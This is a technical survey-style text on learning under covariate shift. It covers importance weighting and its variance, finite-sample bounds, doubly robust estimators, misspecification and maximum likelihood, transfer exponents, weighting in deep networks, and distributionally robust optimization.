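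Small shifts in many features reduce the effective sample size more, because the mean squared weights of independent features multiply. If the training and test inputs follow unit Gaussians whose means differ by one standard deviation in each of 10 dimensions, each dimension contributes a factor of e. The mean squared weight is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a million training examples have an effective sample size of about 45. The weight exceeds 148 for half of all test inputs but for only about 0.08% of training inputs.

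The mean squared weight can also be infinite. For two Gaussians with the same centre, this happens when Q's variance is at least twice P's, because the squared weight then grows at least as fast as P's density falls. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) gives an example with a test standard deviation of 10 and a training standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of n training inputs then has a weight of order n^0.99, while the expected sum of all n weights is n. One or two examples can therefore determine which classifier the learner chooses.

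Their experiment shows the same effect. Training and test inputs came from different mixtures of two Gaussians in the plane, and the learner chose among lines tangent to a circle that enclosed the positive examples. When the training standard deviation was 0.75 times the test standard deviation, the error fell quickly as the sample grew. When it was 0.3 times, which makes the mean square of the weights infinite, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples and varied widely over 40 runs.

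### Bounds for known weights

Shimodaira's theory described the limit of ever larger samples. Cortes and colleagues gave guarantees for finite ones, assuming that the learner knows w exactly and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. If no weight exceeds M and the class has N classifiers, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier h in it satisfies

R_Q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M·(ln N + ln(1/δ))/(3n) + √(2·E_P[w²]·(ln N + ln(1/δ))/n),

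where R̂_w(h) is the weighted error on the training sample. The maximum weight M appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n. The slower term, which dominates for large n, depends on the mean square. For the two models of the example with δ = 5%, the two terms together come to 26.7 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 2.5 points for 100,000. The smaller sample would usually be enough to find the better model in practice, but it is too small for the bound to certify the choice, since the models' test risks differ by 15.4 points.

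For unbounded weights, Cortes and colleagues need only a finite mean square and weights that are never zero. Their bound is then

R_Q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4)·√(E_P[w²])·((d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n)^(3/8),

where d is the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued losses. The exponent 3/8 replaces 1/2, so halving the margin takes about 6.3 times as much data rather than 4. With d = 10, δ = 5% and a million examples, the margin is 24 points for the two-group weights. For the Gaussians that differ in 10 dimensions it is about 12.5, or 1,250 points, which is useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 100%.

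A lower bound confirms that the error of the weighted estimate depends on the mean square of the weights. A classifier that is always wrong has a test risk of 1, and its weighted training error is the average weight in the sample. That average fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of √((E_P[w²] − 1)/n), or 8.4 percentage points for 1,000 examples of the two-group data. Cortes and colleagues prove that if the weights are bounded and the class contains such a classifier, then with at least a fixed probability some classifier's weighted error differs from its test risk by at least half that standard deviation. The fixed probability is only about 0.1%, so the theorem establishes the form of the dependence better than its size.

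### Unbounded ratios that have to be estimated

The bounds above assume known weights, and most theory for estimated weights assumes that the weights are bounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* covers weights that are both unknown and unbounded. For example, if training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the test density is −ln x, the weights grow without limit near 0, but their mean square over the training distribution is 2, so the effective sample size is about half the number of training points.

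The method first estimates the relative ratio φ(x) = q(x)/((1 − α)·p(x) + α·q(x)), which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q and can never exceed 1/α. It then cuts off values too close to 1/α and converts the result back to a weight with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). For α = 1/2 and group B, φ is 1.8 and the weight is 9, but an estimate of 1.7 would give a weight of 5.7 and an estimate of 1.9 a weight of 19. The method needs the cut-off because small errors in φ near the maximum, here 2, cause large errors in the weight. The cut-off rises as the sample grows.

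The paper's theorem allows any ratio with a finite moment of order m above 2, meaning the average of w^m under P is finite. But the exponent in its error rate contains the factor 1 − 4/m, so the bound shrinks with more data only if m is above 4. To reach the nearly optimal rate at every level of smoothness the paper considers, the method also needs n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution for n labelled examples, where ι measures the smoothness of the relative ratio. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled examples require a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution when ι = 1, and 100 million when ι = 1/2, the least smooth case the theory covers.

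### Weighting only what matters for the label

Reweighting corrects for every difference between P and Q, including differences unrelated to the label. In the 10-dimensional Gaussian example, suppose only one feature affects the label. Weights based on that feature alone have a mean square of e rather than e¹⁰, so a million training examples give an effective sample size of about 368,000 instead of 45.

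*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm meant to find the relevant features automatically. The algorithm learns a low-dimensional representation from labelled training data, then trains a classifier on that representation to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The classifier's odds that an input came from the test set become the weights for training the final predictor. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. The new weight is the average of w over all training inputs with the same representation, so its mean square is no larger than that of w.

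It also makes the weights easier to estimate. For equally smooth functions, the bound on the excess risk improves from n^(−β/(2β+k)) with k original features to n^(−β/(2β+d)) with d learned ones, where n is the number of examples and β is the smoothness. With β = 1 and a million examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.87 for 100 features and 0.14 for 5. In experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had higher average accuracy than the three versions that left out the learned representation, the weighting, or both.

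These rates assume that the density ratio is bounded and that the learned representation is exactly sufficient. Exact sufficiency is a strong condition for anything fitted to finite data. In the two-group example, a representation that merged groups A and B would give every input a weight of 1, which would undo the correction. The general bound of Jiao and colleagues covers imperfect representations by adding a term for the information they lose, but measuring that term would require labels from Q.

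### Flattened and clipped weights

Flattening and clipping are simpler ways to reduce the variance, at the expense of some bias. Flattening replaces each weight w with w^λ for an exponent λ between 0 and 1, while clipping replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold. The table shows their effect on 1,000 training points from the two-group example, with effective sample sizes adjusted for weights that no longer average 1.

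| Weights | Weight share of group B | Effective sample size | Weighted risk, model 1 | Weighted risk, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 10% | 1,000 | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| Flattened (λ = 1/2) | 50% | 360 | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Clipped at 3 | 75% | 176 | 23.0% | 11.5% |
| Full (λ = 1) | 90% | 123 | 27.2% | 11.8% |

Taking the square root of the weights nearly triples the effective sample size compared with full weighting and still favours model 2. Any exponent λ above about 0.32 would also favour model 2. With other models this compromise could fail, so the learner needs a way to choose λ.

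Clipping helps less when the large weights are correct. In the experiment by Cortes and colleagues, at the milder ratio of 0.75, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They had more success when they sorted the examples by weight, divided them into equal groups and gave each example its group's average weight. When they chose the number of groups by 10-fold cross-validation, the error fell faster than with the original weights.

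Ordinary cross-validation measures held-out error on P, so it would choose λ = 0 and model 1 in this example. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by w(x), which makes the score an unbiased estimate of test risk if w is correct. But the score has the same variance problem as weighted training. It also can't be used to choose between estimates of w, as Sugiyama and colleagues explain, because the weights have to be fixed before scoring starts. If each estimate supplied the weights for its own score, an estimate that nearly ignored group B would give model 1 a score of about 2% and be selected. KLIEP therefore selects its settings with a separate score that uses no labels.

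Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, combine linear least-squares models fitted with several values of λ instead of choosing one value. When the true function is not linear in the chosen features, only λ = 1 is sure to give the best linear model for Q as the sample grows, although smaller values may do better on a finite sample. In this case, their average performs as well, in the limit, as the best possible mixture of the candidates. When the linear model is correct, every λ gives the same answer as the sample grows, and the method puts nearly all its weight near λ = 0, where the variance is lowest. Both results hold only in the limit, so neither bounds the error on a particular sample.

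### Doubly robust estimators

Weighting uses the labels of training examples but not a model's predictions on the test inputs. Doubly robust methods use both. They are easiest to understand when the goal is to estimate an average under Q, which *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Blasiok, 2026) treats as the core problem of covariate shift. The paper gives efficient algorithms, with bounds on the data and computation required, for estimating the test average of any unknown bounded function from labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs.

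Suppose a disease affects 10% of group A and 50% of group B, so its rate under Q is 46%. A preliminary model, called the pilot, predicts 10% for A and 40% for B. Suppose the estimated weights are 0.44 for A and 6 for B, instead of the true weights of 1/9 and 9.

- The pilot alone predicts a rate of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 37%, which is 9 points too low.
- Weighting alone gives 0.9 × 0.44 × 10% + 0.1 × 6 × 50% = 34%, which is 12 points too low.
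- The doubly robust estimate starts from the pilot's 37% and adds the weighted average of its errors on the training data, 0.1 × 6 × 10% = 6%. The result is 43%, which is 3 points too low.

The weight on group B is a third too small, so the correction removes two thirds of the pilot's error. None of the pilot's error would remain after the correction if either the weights or the pilot were right.

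Kato and colleagues adapted this idea to covariate shift in 2023. For a pilot g, estimated weights ŵ, n training examples and m test inputs x′, their method chooses the predictor f that minimizes

(1/n)·Σ ŵ(x)·[(y − f(x))² − (g(x) − f(x))²] + (1/m)·Σ (g(x′) − f(x′))².

The second sum uses the pilot's predictions as labels for the test inputs. The first corrects for the difference between the real labels and the pilot's predictions on the training data. If ŵ is right, the two pilot terms cancel on average and leave ordinary importance weighting. If g is right, the first sum has the same average for every f, so errors in ŵ no longer affect the choice of f.

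*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* gives the first finite-sample guarantee for this method. The excess test risk is at most 4 times the product of the root-mean-square errors of ŵ and g under P, plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the richness of the class. The bound for plain weighting contains the error in ŵ itself instead of this product. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), then at n = 10,000 each is about 0.1, ignoring constants, and their product is about 0.01. The paper also proves a faster rate of 1/n for correctly specified parametric models.

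The remaining terms can be large, and they grow with the upper limit on the estimated weights. With a limit of 9, a pilot whose predictions lie between −1 and 1, and δ = 5%, one of them is about 0.69 even with a million inputs from each distribution. For comparison, the largest possible squared error is 4. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the true regression function, and in that case ordinary training without weights also converges to the right answer.

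## When ordinary training is enough without reweighting

Whether reweighting helps depends largely on whether the model can express the true rule. Suppose the rule is y = x², without noise. The training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the test inputs evenly from 1 to 2. The density ratio is 0 below 1 and 2 above it, so weighted training uses only the upper half of the training data. The table gives the mean squared errors of least-squares fits to a very large sample.

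| Fit | Error on P | Error on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted line, 2x − 2/3 | 4/45 (0.089) | 4/45 (0.089) |
| Weighted line, 3x − 13/6 | 121/180 (0.672) | 1/180 (0.006) |
| Parabola, with or without weights | 0 | 0 |

The weighted line has a sixteenth of the unweighted line's test error. It fits badly for inputs below 1, but no test inputs fall there. The unweighted line has the same error on P and Q, so comparing the two errors would not reveal the problem. Once the model includes an x² term, weighted and unweighted training both find the true rule, so the weights make no difference.

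A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x), and misspecified otherwise. The best setting of a well-specified model stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes, because that setting is right at every input. A misspecified model is wrong at some inputs whatever its parameters, and reweighting the training data influences which inputs those are.

Weighting can increase the error when the labels are noisy. If the noise has variance σ², the parabola fitted to n examples has a mean squared error on Q of about 3σ²/n without weights and 6σ²/n with them, because weighting discards half the data.

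### Checking whether weights could matter

Ordinary training can be enough even without correct specification, if one model in the class has the lowest expected loss at every input. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014) call this weaker condition pointwise domination in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*. The dominating model is the best choice for any Q. In the two-group example, neither model dominates, since model 1 is better on group A and model 2 on group B. A third classifier that uses model 1 on A and model 2 on B would dominate if added to the class. Its training risk of 3.0% would be the lowest of the three, so ERM would find it without weights, and its test risk of 11.0% would also be the lowest.

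Wen and colleagues consider pointwise domination almost never true of real data, but coming close to it may be enough. If a fitted line stays within 0.1 of the true curve over the whole range of inputs, its misspecification adds at most 0.01 to the mean squared error under any Q on that range, so there is little for reweighting to correct.

White proposed a test for misspecification in 1981. If a regression model is correct, weighted and unweighted least squares converge to the same answer for suitable weights, so a difference larger than chance would explain is evidence against the model. The two lines in the table differ by this much, while the two parabolas agree. Agreement is weaker evidence for the model, because the test can only detect errors where there are training data. For example, a rule that followed x² up to 2 and then levelled off would pass.

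### The optimality of maximum likelihood

Shimodaira showed that, for a well-specified model and a large sample, ordinary maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood methods. This left open whether a different kind of method could do better, and how well maximum likelihood performs with limited data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) answers both questions for a broad range of parametric models.

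Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. With Gaussian noise of constant variance it is the same as least squares. The Fisher information is a matrix that measures how precisely an average example determines the parameters. Let I_P be this matrix for training inputs and I_Q the same matrix for test inputs. For linear regression with noise of variance 1, they are the averages of x·xᵀ under P and Q. The theorem says that, once n passes a threshold, the excess test risk of ordinary maximum likelihood is at most

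c·Tr(I_Q·I_P⁻¹)·log(k/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where k is the number of parameters, c is a constant and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Risk here means the average negative log-likelihood. The matrix I_P⁻¹/n describes the errors in the estimated parameters, and I_Q converts them into test loss. If P = Q, the trace is simply k.

A matching lower bound shows that no method can guarantee an expected excess risk below Tr(I_Q·I_P⁻¹)/(50n) for all true parameters in a small region, again for large enough n. The bound holds for each fixed pair P and Q, so it applies even to a learner that knows both distributions exactly. Knowing the true weights or having unlimited unlabelled test inputs therefore could not improve on ordinary training by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

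The trace can be small even when the weights are very uneven. Ge and colleagues show that it equals ‖a‖² + s²k for linear regression through the origin with k features, where the training inputs are unit Gaussians centred at zero and the test inputs are Gaussians with mean a and variance s² in each direction. The earlier example of a shift by one standard deviation in each of 10 dimensions gives 10 + 10 = 20, compared with 10 without a shift, so ordinary training needs about twice as much data as it would if P equalled Q. For weighted training, the corresponding large-sample formula gives about 280,000 instead of 20, because the mean squared weight is about 22,000.

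Overlap is not necessary either. Suppose the training inputs for the parabola are spread from 0 to 1 and the test inputs from 1 to 2. No weights exist, since every test input lies outside P's support, but the trace is finite. Its value is 255, compared with 3 if the training inputs came from Q, so learning takes about 85 times as much data. This extrapolation depends entirely on the model being correct. If the true rule followed x² up to 1 and stayed at 1 beyond that, the training data would look the same, but the fitted parabola would have a mean squared error of about 2.5 on Q.

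For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues show that weighted maximum likelihood converges to the best model for Q, while ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to a worse one. Their rate for the weighted version is also of order 1/n, but it assumes a bounded density ratio. Their proof that weighting is optimal in this setting covers only a specially constructed case, so it is much weaker than the lower bound for well-specified models.

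They argue that well-specified models are increasingly relevant because large modern models can express almost any rule. However, the theorem covers such models less well. The sample size must exceed a threshold that grows with the number of parameters (of order k⁴ or more in their result for logistic regression), and the basic version requires the training loss to have a single minimum. Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, and many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well.

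### Rates when the rule is only known to be smooth

Between a formula with a few parameters and an arbitrary rule lies the assumption that the rule is smooth. Kernel ridge regression uses it by choosing the function f that minimizes

(1/n)·Σ (y − f(x))² + τ·‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study how its test error depends on the shift, assuming that the true function has a finite norm.

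If the density ratio is at most M, unweighted ridge regression achieves the best possible worst-case rate up to a logarithmic factor. The error is of order M·D/n for functions built from D basis functions and (M/n)^(2/3) for one common class of smooth functions. In both cases, n training examples give about the same error as n/M examples from the test distribution. With M = 8, the error for the smooth class is up to four times as large as without a shift.

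The learner needs M to choose the penalty, but it doesn't need the weights. The best τ for the smooth class is proportional to M^(−1/3), so it is half as large for M = 8 as for M = 1. A weaker penalty allows a rougher function, which increases the variance but reduces the bias where Q is dense and P is sparse. Ordinary cross-validation may therefore choose too strong a penalty.

The guarantee can fail if the learner replaces the ridge penalty with a fixed limit on the norm. Suppose the learner knows that the true function has norm 1 and picks the best-fitting function with norm at most 1. Without a shift, this method is also optimal. Under a shift, Ma and colleagues construct cases where its error is at least of order M³/n². If M grows like n^(2/3), that error never falls below a fixed constant, while the error of ridge regression still shrinks like n^(−2/9), up to logarithms. The constraint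 moves the fit closer to the truth as measured on P, which can move it further away on Q. In simulations of these cases with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, the squared norm of the ridge solution rose steadily with M, well beyond the norm of the true function.

The argument for unweighted ridge regression no longer holds when the density ratio is unbounded, so Ma and colleagues return to weighting, with the weights capped at √(n·V²). Here n is the number of examples and V² is an upper limit on the mean squared weight. With 10,000 examples and V² = 4, the cap is 200. For D basis functions, the error is of order V²·D/n, up to logarithms, compared with the √(V²·D/n) that follows from the bounds of Cortes and colleagues.

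This is consistent with the optimality of unweighted maximum likelihood, because Ge and colleagues take one pair P and Q at a time and let the required sample size depend on that pair, whereas Ma and colleagues need a single bound that holds for every pair in the shift family. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends sharp rates of this kind to other losses, including those for quantile regression and classification.

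### Transfer exponents

A bound on the density ratio is a crude measure of how well P covers Q. Kpotufe and Martinet instead compare the probabilities that P and Q give to small neighbourhoods. Their transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which there is a constant C > 0 such that, around almost every test input, a ball of any radius r ≤ 1 has a probability under P of at least C·r^γ times its probability under Q. Distances are scaled so that the input space has diameter 1.

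If the density ratio is bounded, γ is 0. If P is spread over a plane and Q over a line in that plane, the density ratio does not exist, but γ is 1, because a small disc of radius r centred on the line contains a share of P proportional to r² and a share of Q proportional to r. If P is spread over the line and Q over the plane, γ is infinite. In an intermediate case, Q is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and P has density |x|. Here γ is also 1, although the mean squared weight is infinite.

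Suppose Q is spread fairly evenly over k dimensions and the probability of each label changes at a limited rate between nearby inputs. Then n_P training labels are worth about

n_P^((k+2)/(k+2+γ))

test labels, and the excess error depends on the sum of this number and n_Q, the number of real test labels. The next table applies the formula to 10,000 training labels and k = 1, ignoring constants, for a problem where few inputs have label probabilities close to 50%.

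| γ | Worth in test labels | Excess error without test labels | With 1,000 test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 100 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

A thousand test labels barely change the error in the first row but cut it by four fifths in the last. An unweighted vote among the nearest neighbours in the pooled data achieves these rates. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can achieve a better rate, even one that knows the input distributions exactly.

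Since the learner rarely knows γ, they also give a procedure that chooses which test labels to request without using γ. Roughly, it requests the label of a test input only if fewer than half of the input's nearest neighbours already have one. The procedure comes close to the best rate, and it usually requests no labels when the training sample is large compared with the number of test labels available.

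The transfer exponent γ and the mean squared weight measure different things. Ma and colleagues point out that for two Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, the mean squared weight can be finite while γ is infinite.

These neighbourhoods do not depend on the concept class, even though the class can make learning much easier. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* defines an exponent ρ that does depend on it, as the smallest ρ such that, for every classifier in the class, the excess test error raised to the power ρ is at most a constant times the excess training error. With ρ = 1, the bound on excess test error shrinks in proportion to the excess training error. With ρ = 2 and a constant of 1, guaranteeing an excess test error of at most 1% requires an excess training error of at most 0.01%.

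If the true cut-off for threshold classifiers is 0.5, training inputs are spread from 0 to 2 and test inputs from 0 to 1, then no classifier's test error is more than twice its training error. So ρ is 1, and learning from P is nearly as fast as learning from Q. Yet some thresholds have test and training errors that differ by 25 percentage points, so a bound that adds the largest such difference cannot fall below 25%. If the classifiers are planes through the origin, P and Q can even lie on separate spheres around it, because each classifier has the same error on both spheres.

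For a class of VC dimension d and noiseless labels, the best achievable error with n_P training labels and n_Q test labels is about the smaller of (d/n_P)^(1/ρ) and d/n_Q. With d = 10 and ρ = 2, 1,000 test labels are as useful as 100,000 training labels. A learner that knew which sample was more informative could therefore ignore the other and lose at most a constant factor. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* shows how to get the same rate without this knowledge, by minimizing the error on test labels among classifiers that also have a low training error. Choosing between the two samples with held-out test labels can be much worse, because the noise in that comparison shrinks only like 1/√n_Q.

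The exponent ρ can also be below 1. If P concentrates its inputs near the true cut-off, where examples are most informative, the error falls faster with training data than it would with test data. With ρ = 1/2, the error shrinks like 1/n_P² instead of 1/n_Q.

All of these rates for concept classes assume that the best classifier for P is also a best classifier for Q. This assumption plays the same role as correct specification does for maximum likelihood. Without it, the rate has an extra term equal to the excess test error of the best classifier for P. If the two-group class contains only models 1 and 2, this term is 15.4 percentage points, and more training data does not reduce it.

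### Weights in large neural networks

Large neural networks can often fit every training example. When a network does, its weighted training error is zero for any choice of importance weights, so this error cannot show which of the many perfect fits will do best on Q.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what weights do in this situation. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, varying the weight of one class relative to the other from 1/256 to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, about the same as the 78% agreement among networks with the same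 weights and different random starting points. They found the same pattern with other network designs and with BERT, a language model that they trained to recognize paraphrases.

When a linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, scaling up its parameters makes its predictions more confident and always reduces the usual cross-entropy loss. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2017 that, under gradient descent, the classifier's boundary then approaches the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the closest training examples. That boundary depends on where the examples are and not on their weights.

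The weights have less influence on the decision boundary as the scale of the classifier's scores grows. Suppose a negative example with weight 1 is at −1, a positive example with weight 256 is at +1, and the classifier's score is s·x + b. For correctly classified examples, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the score for a positive example and minus the score for a negative one. At a given scale s, the best b is ln(256)/2, or about 2.8, which puts the boundary at −2.8/s. The weight therefore moves the boundary from 0 to −0.28 when s is 10, but only to −0.03 when s is 100. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this process for deep networks.

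An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, keeps s from growing, so the effect of the weights need not fade. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the penalty restored part of this effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the density ratio. Early stopping has the same problem. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that with a finite number of training steps, weights can still influence generalization through the margin and the balance between training and test distributions.

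Changing the loss is another remedy. If the loss in the small case shrinks like 1/m instead of e^(−m), the best boundary is at −0.88 for every s, so the weights have a permanent effect. But there are no training examples between −1 and +1, so the data can't be used to tell whether −0.88 is a better boundary than 0. Restoring the weights' effect therefore does not by itself make the classifier more accurate on Q.

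Byrd and Lipton weighted examples by class, which corrects for label shift, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about covariate shift. The same mechanism applies to any fixed positive weights if the network separates the data. But weights can still help a predictor that works on learned features, as they did in Jiao and colleagues' experiments.

A network can also fit the training data perfectly without finding the true rule. In the two-group example, a network could label all 1,000 training examples correctly, including the 100 from group B, and still be wrong on 30% of new inputs from that group. Larger weights could not reduce the training error on those 100 examples, because it is already zero. More labelled examples from group B would give the network new information about that group.

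## Training for the worst case within a chosen family of shifts

Reweighting needs a sample of test inputs, and a learner may have to finish training before any exist. Biostatisticians who build a tool for predicting the course of a disease, an example from Wen and colleagues, do not know which clinics will use it. They may still expect the patients there to differ in age or in the ratio of men to women. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) works with this kind of partial knowledge. The learner declares a shift family F and chooses the classifier whose largest risk over the family is smallest:

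min over h of (max over Q in F of R_Q(h)).

Worst-case training is usually described as a game in which the learner chooses a classifier and an adversary then picks the distribution Q in F on which that classifier has the highest risk. If the real test distribution belongs to F, the classifier's test risk cannot exceed its risk on Q.

### Limits on the density ratio

Suppose F contains every Q whose density ratio to P is at most 1/α. Equivalently, F contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of P. With α = 0.2, the family covers every subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the training population, including those nobody has identified in advance.

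Let r(x) be the average loss of h on inputs equal to x. The worst Q gives the maximum weight to the inputs with the highest r until it has used up its probability, so the worst-case risk is the average of r over the worst share α of P. In finance this average is called the conditional value at risk. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, start from its dual formula:

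min over η of (η + (1/α)·E_P[max(r(x) − η, 0)]).

The formula follows from two bounds. For any number η and any Q in the family, the risk E_Q[r(x)] is at most η + E_Q[max(r(x) − η, 0)], which is at most η + (1/α)·E_P[max(r(x) − η, 0)] because Q's density never exceeds 1/α times P's. Both bounds become equalities when Q is the worst distribution and η is the level of r that marks off the worst share α. In the two-group example with α = 0.2, that level is 2% for model 1 and 10% for model 2, so the formula gives 2% + 5 × 0.1 × 28% = 16% for model 1 and 10% + 5 × 0.1 × 2% = 11% for model 2.

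The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number. A simple training procedure repeats three steps.

1. Compute the current model's loss on each training example.
2. Set η to the level that a share α of these losses exceed.
3. Take a gradient step on the examples above η and ignore the rest.

If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the objective is jointly convex in the parameters and η. However, only about αn of the n examples influence each step, so training becomes noisier as the protected subpopulations get smaller.

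Other families limit the average deviation of the ratio from 1 instead of its maximum. An f-divergence ball contains every Q with E_P[f(w)] ≤ δ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and δ is the radius. The choice f(w) = w·ln w gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The worst weights are then proportional to e^(r(x)/γ), with γ set to use up the radius, so they rise smoothly with the loss. The choice f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, show that when Q can only change the mix of known groups and δ is not too large, the worst-case risk in a Pearson ball is

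R_P(h) + √δ·(standard deviation of the group risks under P).

The standard deviation is 8.4 points for model 1 and 0.6 points for model 2. Model 2 therefore has the lower worst-case risk once δ exceeds 0.48, the value at which the adversary can raise group B's share to the break-even point of 31%.

### Why an adversary must not move the labels

The three training steps allow more than covariate shift, because they use the loss on each example in place of the average r(x). This lets the adversary choose examples by their labels as well as their inputs. Duchi and colleagues note that most earlier work on DRO uses such joint families. In the two-group example, a joint adversary puts more weight on the examples the model gets wrong. With ratios up to 5, this raises model 1's training error from 4.8% to 24% and model 2's from 10.2% to 51%.

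| Largest ratio | Model 1, inputs only | Model 2, inputs only | Model 1, inputs and labels | Model 2, inputs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 20.4% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 11.0% | 24.0% | 51.0% |
| 9 | 27.2% | 11.8% | 43.2% | 91.8% |

When shifts can depend only on the inputs, model 2 has the better worst case if the family is wide enough. When they can also depend on the labels, model 1 does better at every radius, so the learner chooses the same model as ordinary training would. The input-only figures assume that an input gives no information about its label beyond its group. If finer features determined the label exactly, an adversary could find the misclassified inputs without looking at labels, and the two kinds of family would give the same worst case.

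Hu and colleagues proved that this collapse happens for every f-divergence ball over inputs and labels. The loss that counts mistakes has only two values, so the adversary gives one weight to all the mistakes and another to all the correct answers. The worst-case error therefore depends only on the training error and rises with it up to 100%. For example, in a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5, the worst-case error is 37% for model 1 and 50% for model 2.

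In practice, training minimizes a smoother surrogate, such as cross-entropy, but this does not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues show that when P is known exactly and the class of classifiers is unrestricted, robust training with the common surrogates can yield the same predictions as the best classifier for P. With finite samples and a model that outputs a single number, every stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalizes large errors more heavily, which makes the model more sensitive to mislabelled examples and other outliers.

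Their experiments support this. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets and measured the worst error when the class proportions could shift within a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5. Joint DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight. Training against an adversary that could change only the class proportions gave a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven. On a dataset of letters, the worst-case error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for joint DRO and 22.5% for the restricted version. The restricted version's ordinary error was 19.3%, compared with 14.3% for ERM. Changing class proportions is label shift, so the experiments support restricting the family of shifts more than they support any particular method for covariate shift.

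### Estimating the worst case over inputs

An input-only family requires r(x), but most datasets contain only one label per input. Duchi and colleagues consider collecting several labels for each input, as when multiple annotators rate the same pair of words. With n inputs, m labels for each and a loss between 0 and 1, the error in estimating the worst-case risk of a fixed model is of order (1/α)·√(1/min(m, n)). With α = 5%, the factor 1/α multiplies the sampling error by 20.

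Without repeated labels, the method assumes that r changes gradually with x and requires the adversary's weights to do the same. To exploit one example with an unlucky label, the adversary must then also raise the weights of its neighbours, most of which have ordinary labels. In the dual problem, this amounts to transferring losses between nearby examples before comparing the losses with η.

A simulated regression shows the difference. The true relationship is y = |x|, and the model is a straight line through the origin. Labels are noisy for the 85% of inputs to the right of zero and exact for the 15% to the left. ERM fits a slope of 1, which is right for the majority but gives an average error of 1 on the left. Joint DRO concentrates on points with large noise, nearly all on the right, so it learns little about the minority. The input-only adversary concentrates on the left-hand points,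 where the error is systematic.

The guarantee for this method is weak in high dimensions. The model's worst-case risk approaches a conservative target at a rate of n^(−(p−1)/(k+1)), where k is the number of features and p is a setting between 1 and 2. With nine features and p = 2, which gives the fastest rate, halving the guaranteed gap between the risk and the target takes 1,024 times as much data. In simulations with 50 features and more than 1,000 examples, however, the method had a lower loss on the worst 5% of inputs than either ERM or joint DRO.

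It also depends on p(y|x) staying fixed. Duchi and colleagues doubt this in cases such as predicting reoffending, where income and location affect the outcome but may be missing from the data. They extend the method by letting such hidden factors change r(x) by up to a declared amount. The result is the input-only family when this amount is zero and the joint family when it grows without limit.

### Moving inputs to new places

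Unlike these families, a Wasserstein ball can put probability on inputs that P never produces. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other, so a small ball allows every input to move slightly. Hu and colleagues associate Wasserstein families with protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, and f-divergence families with protection against reweighting.

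An infinite cost for changing a label keeps the adversary from relabelling examples, but each example still keeps its old label when the adversary moves it. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true label changes at a cut-off of 0.5. In a ball of radius 0.01, the adversary can move every input within 0.1 of the cut-off just across it. The correct classifier then has an error of 20%, although its error is zero under any real covariate shift.

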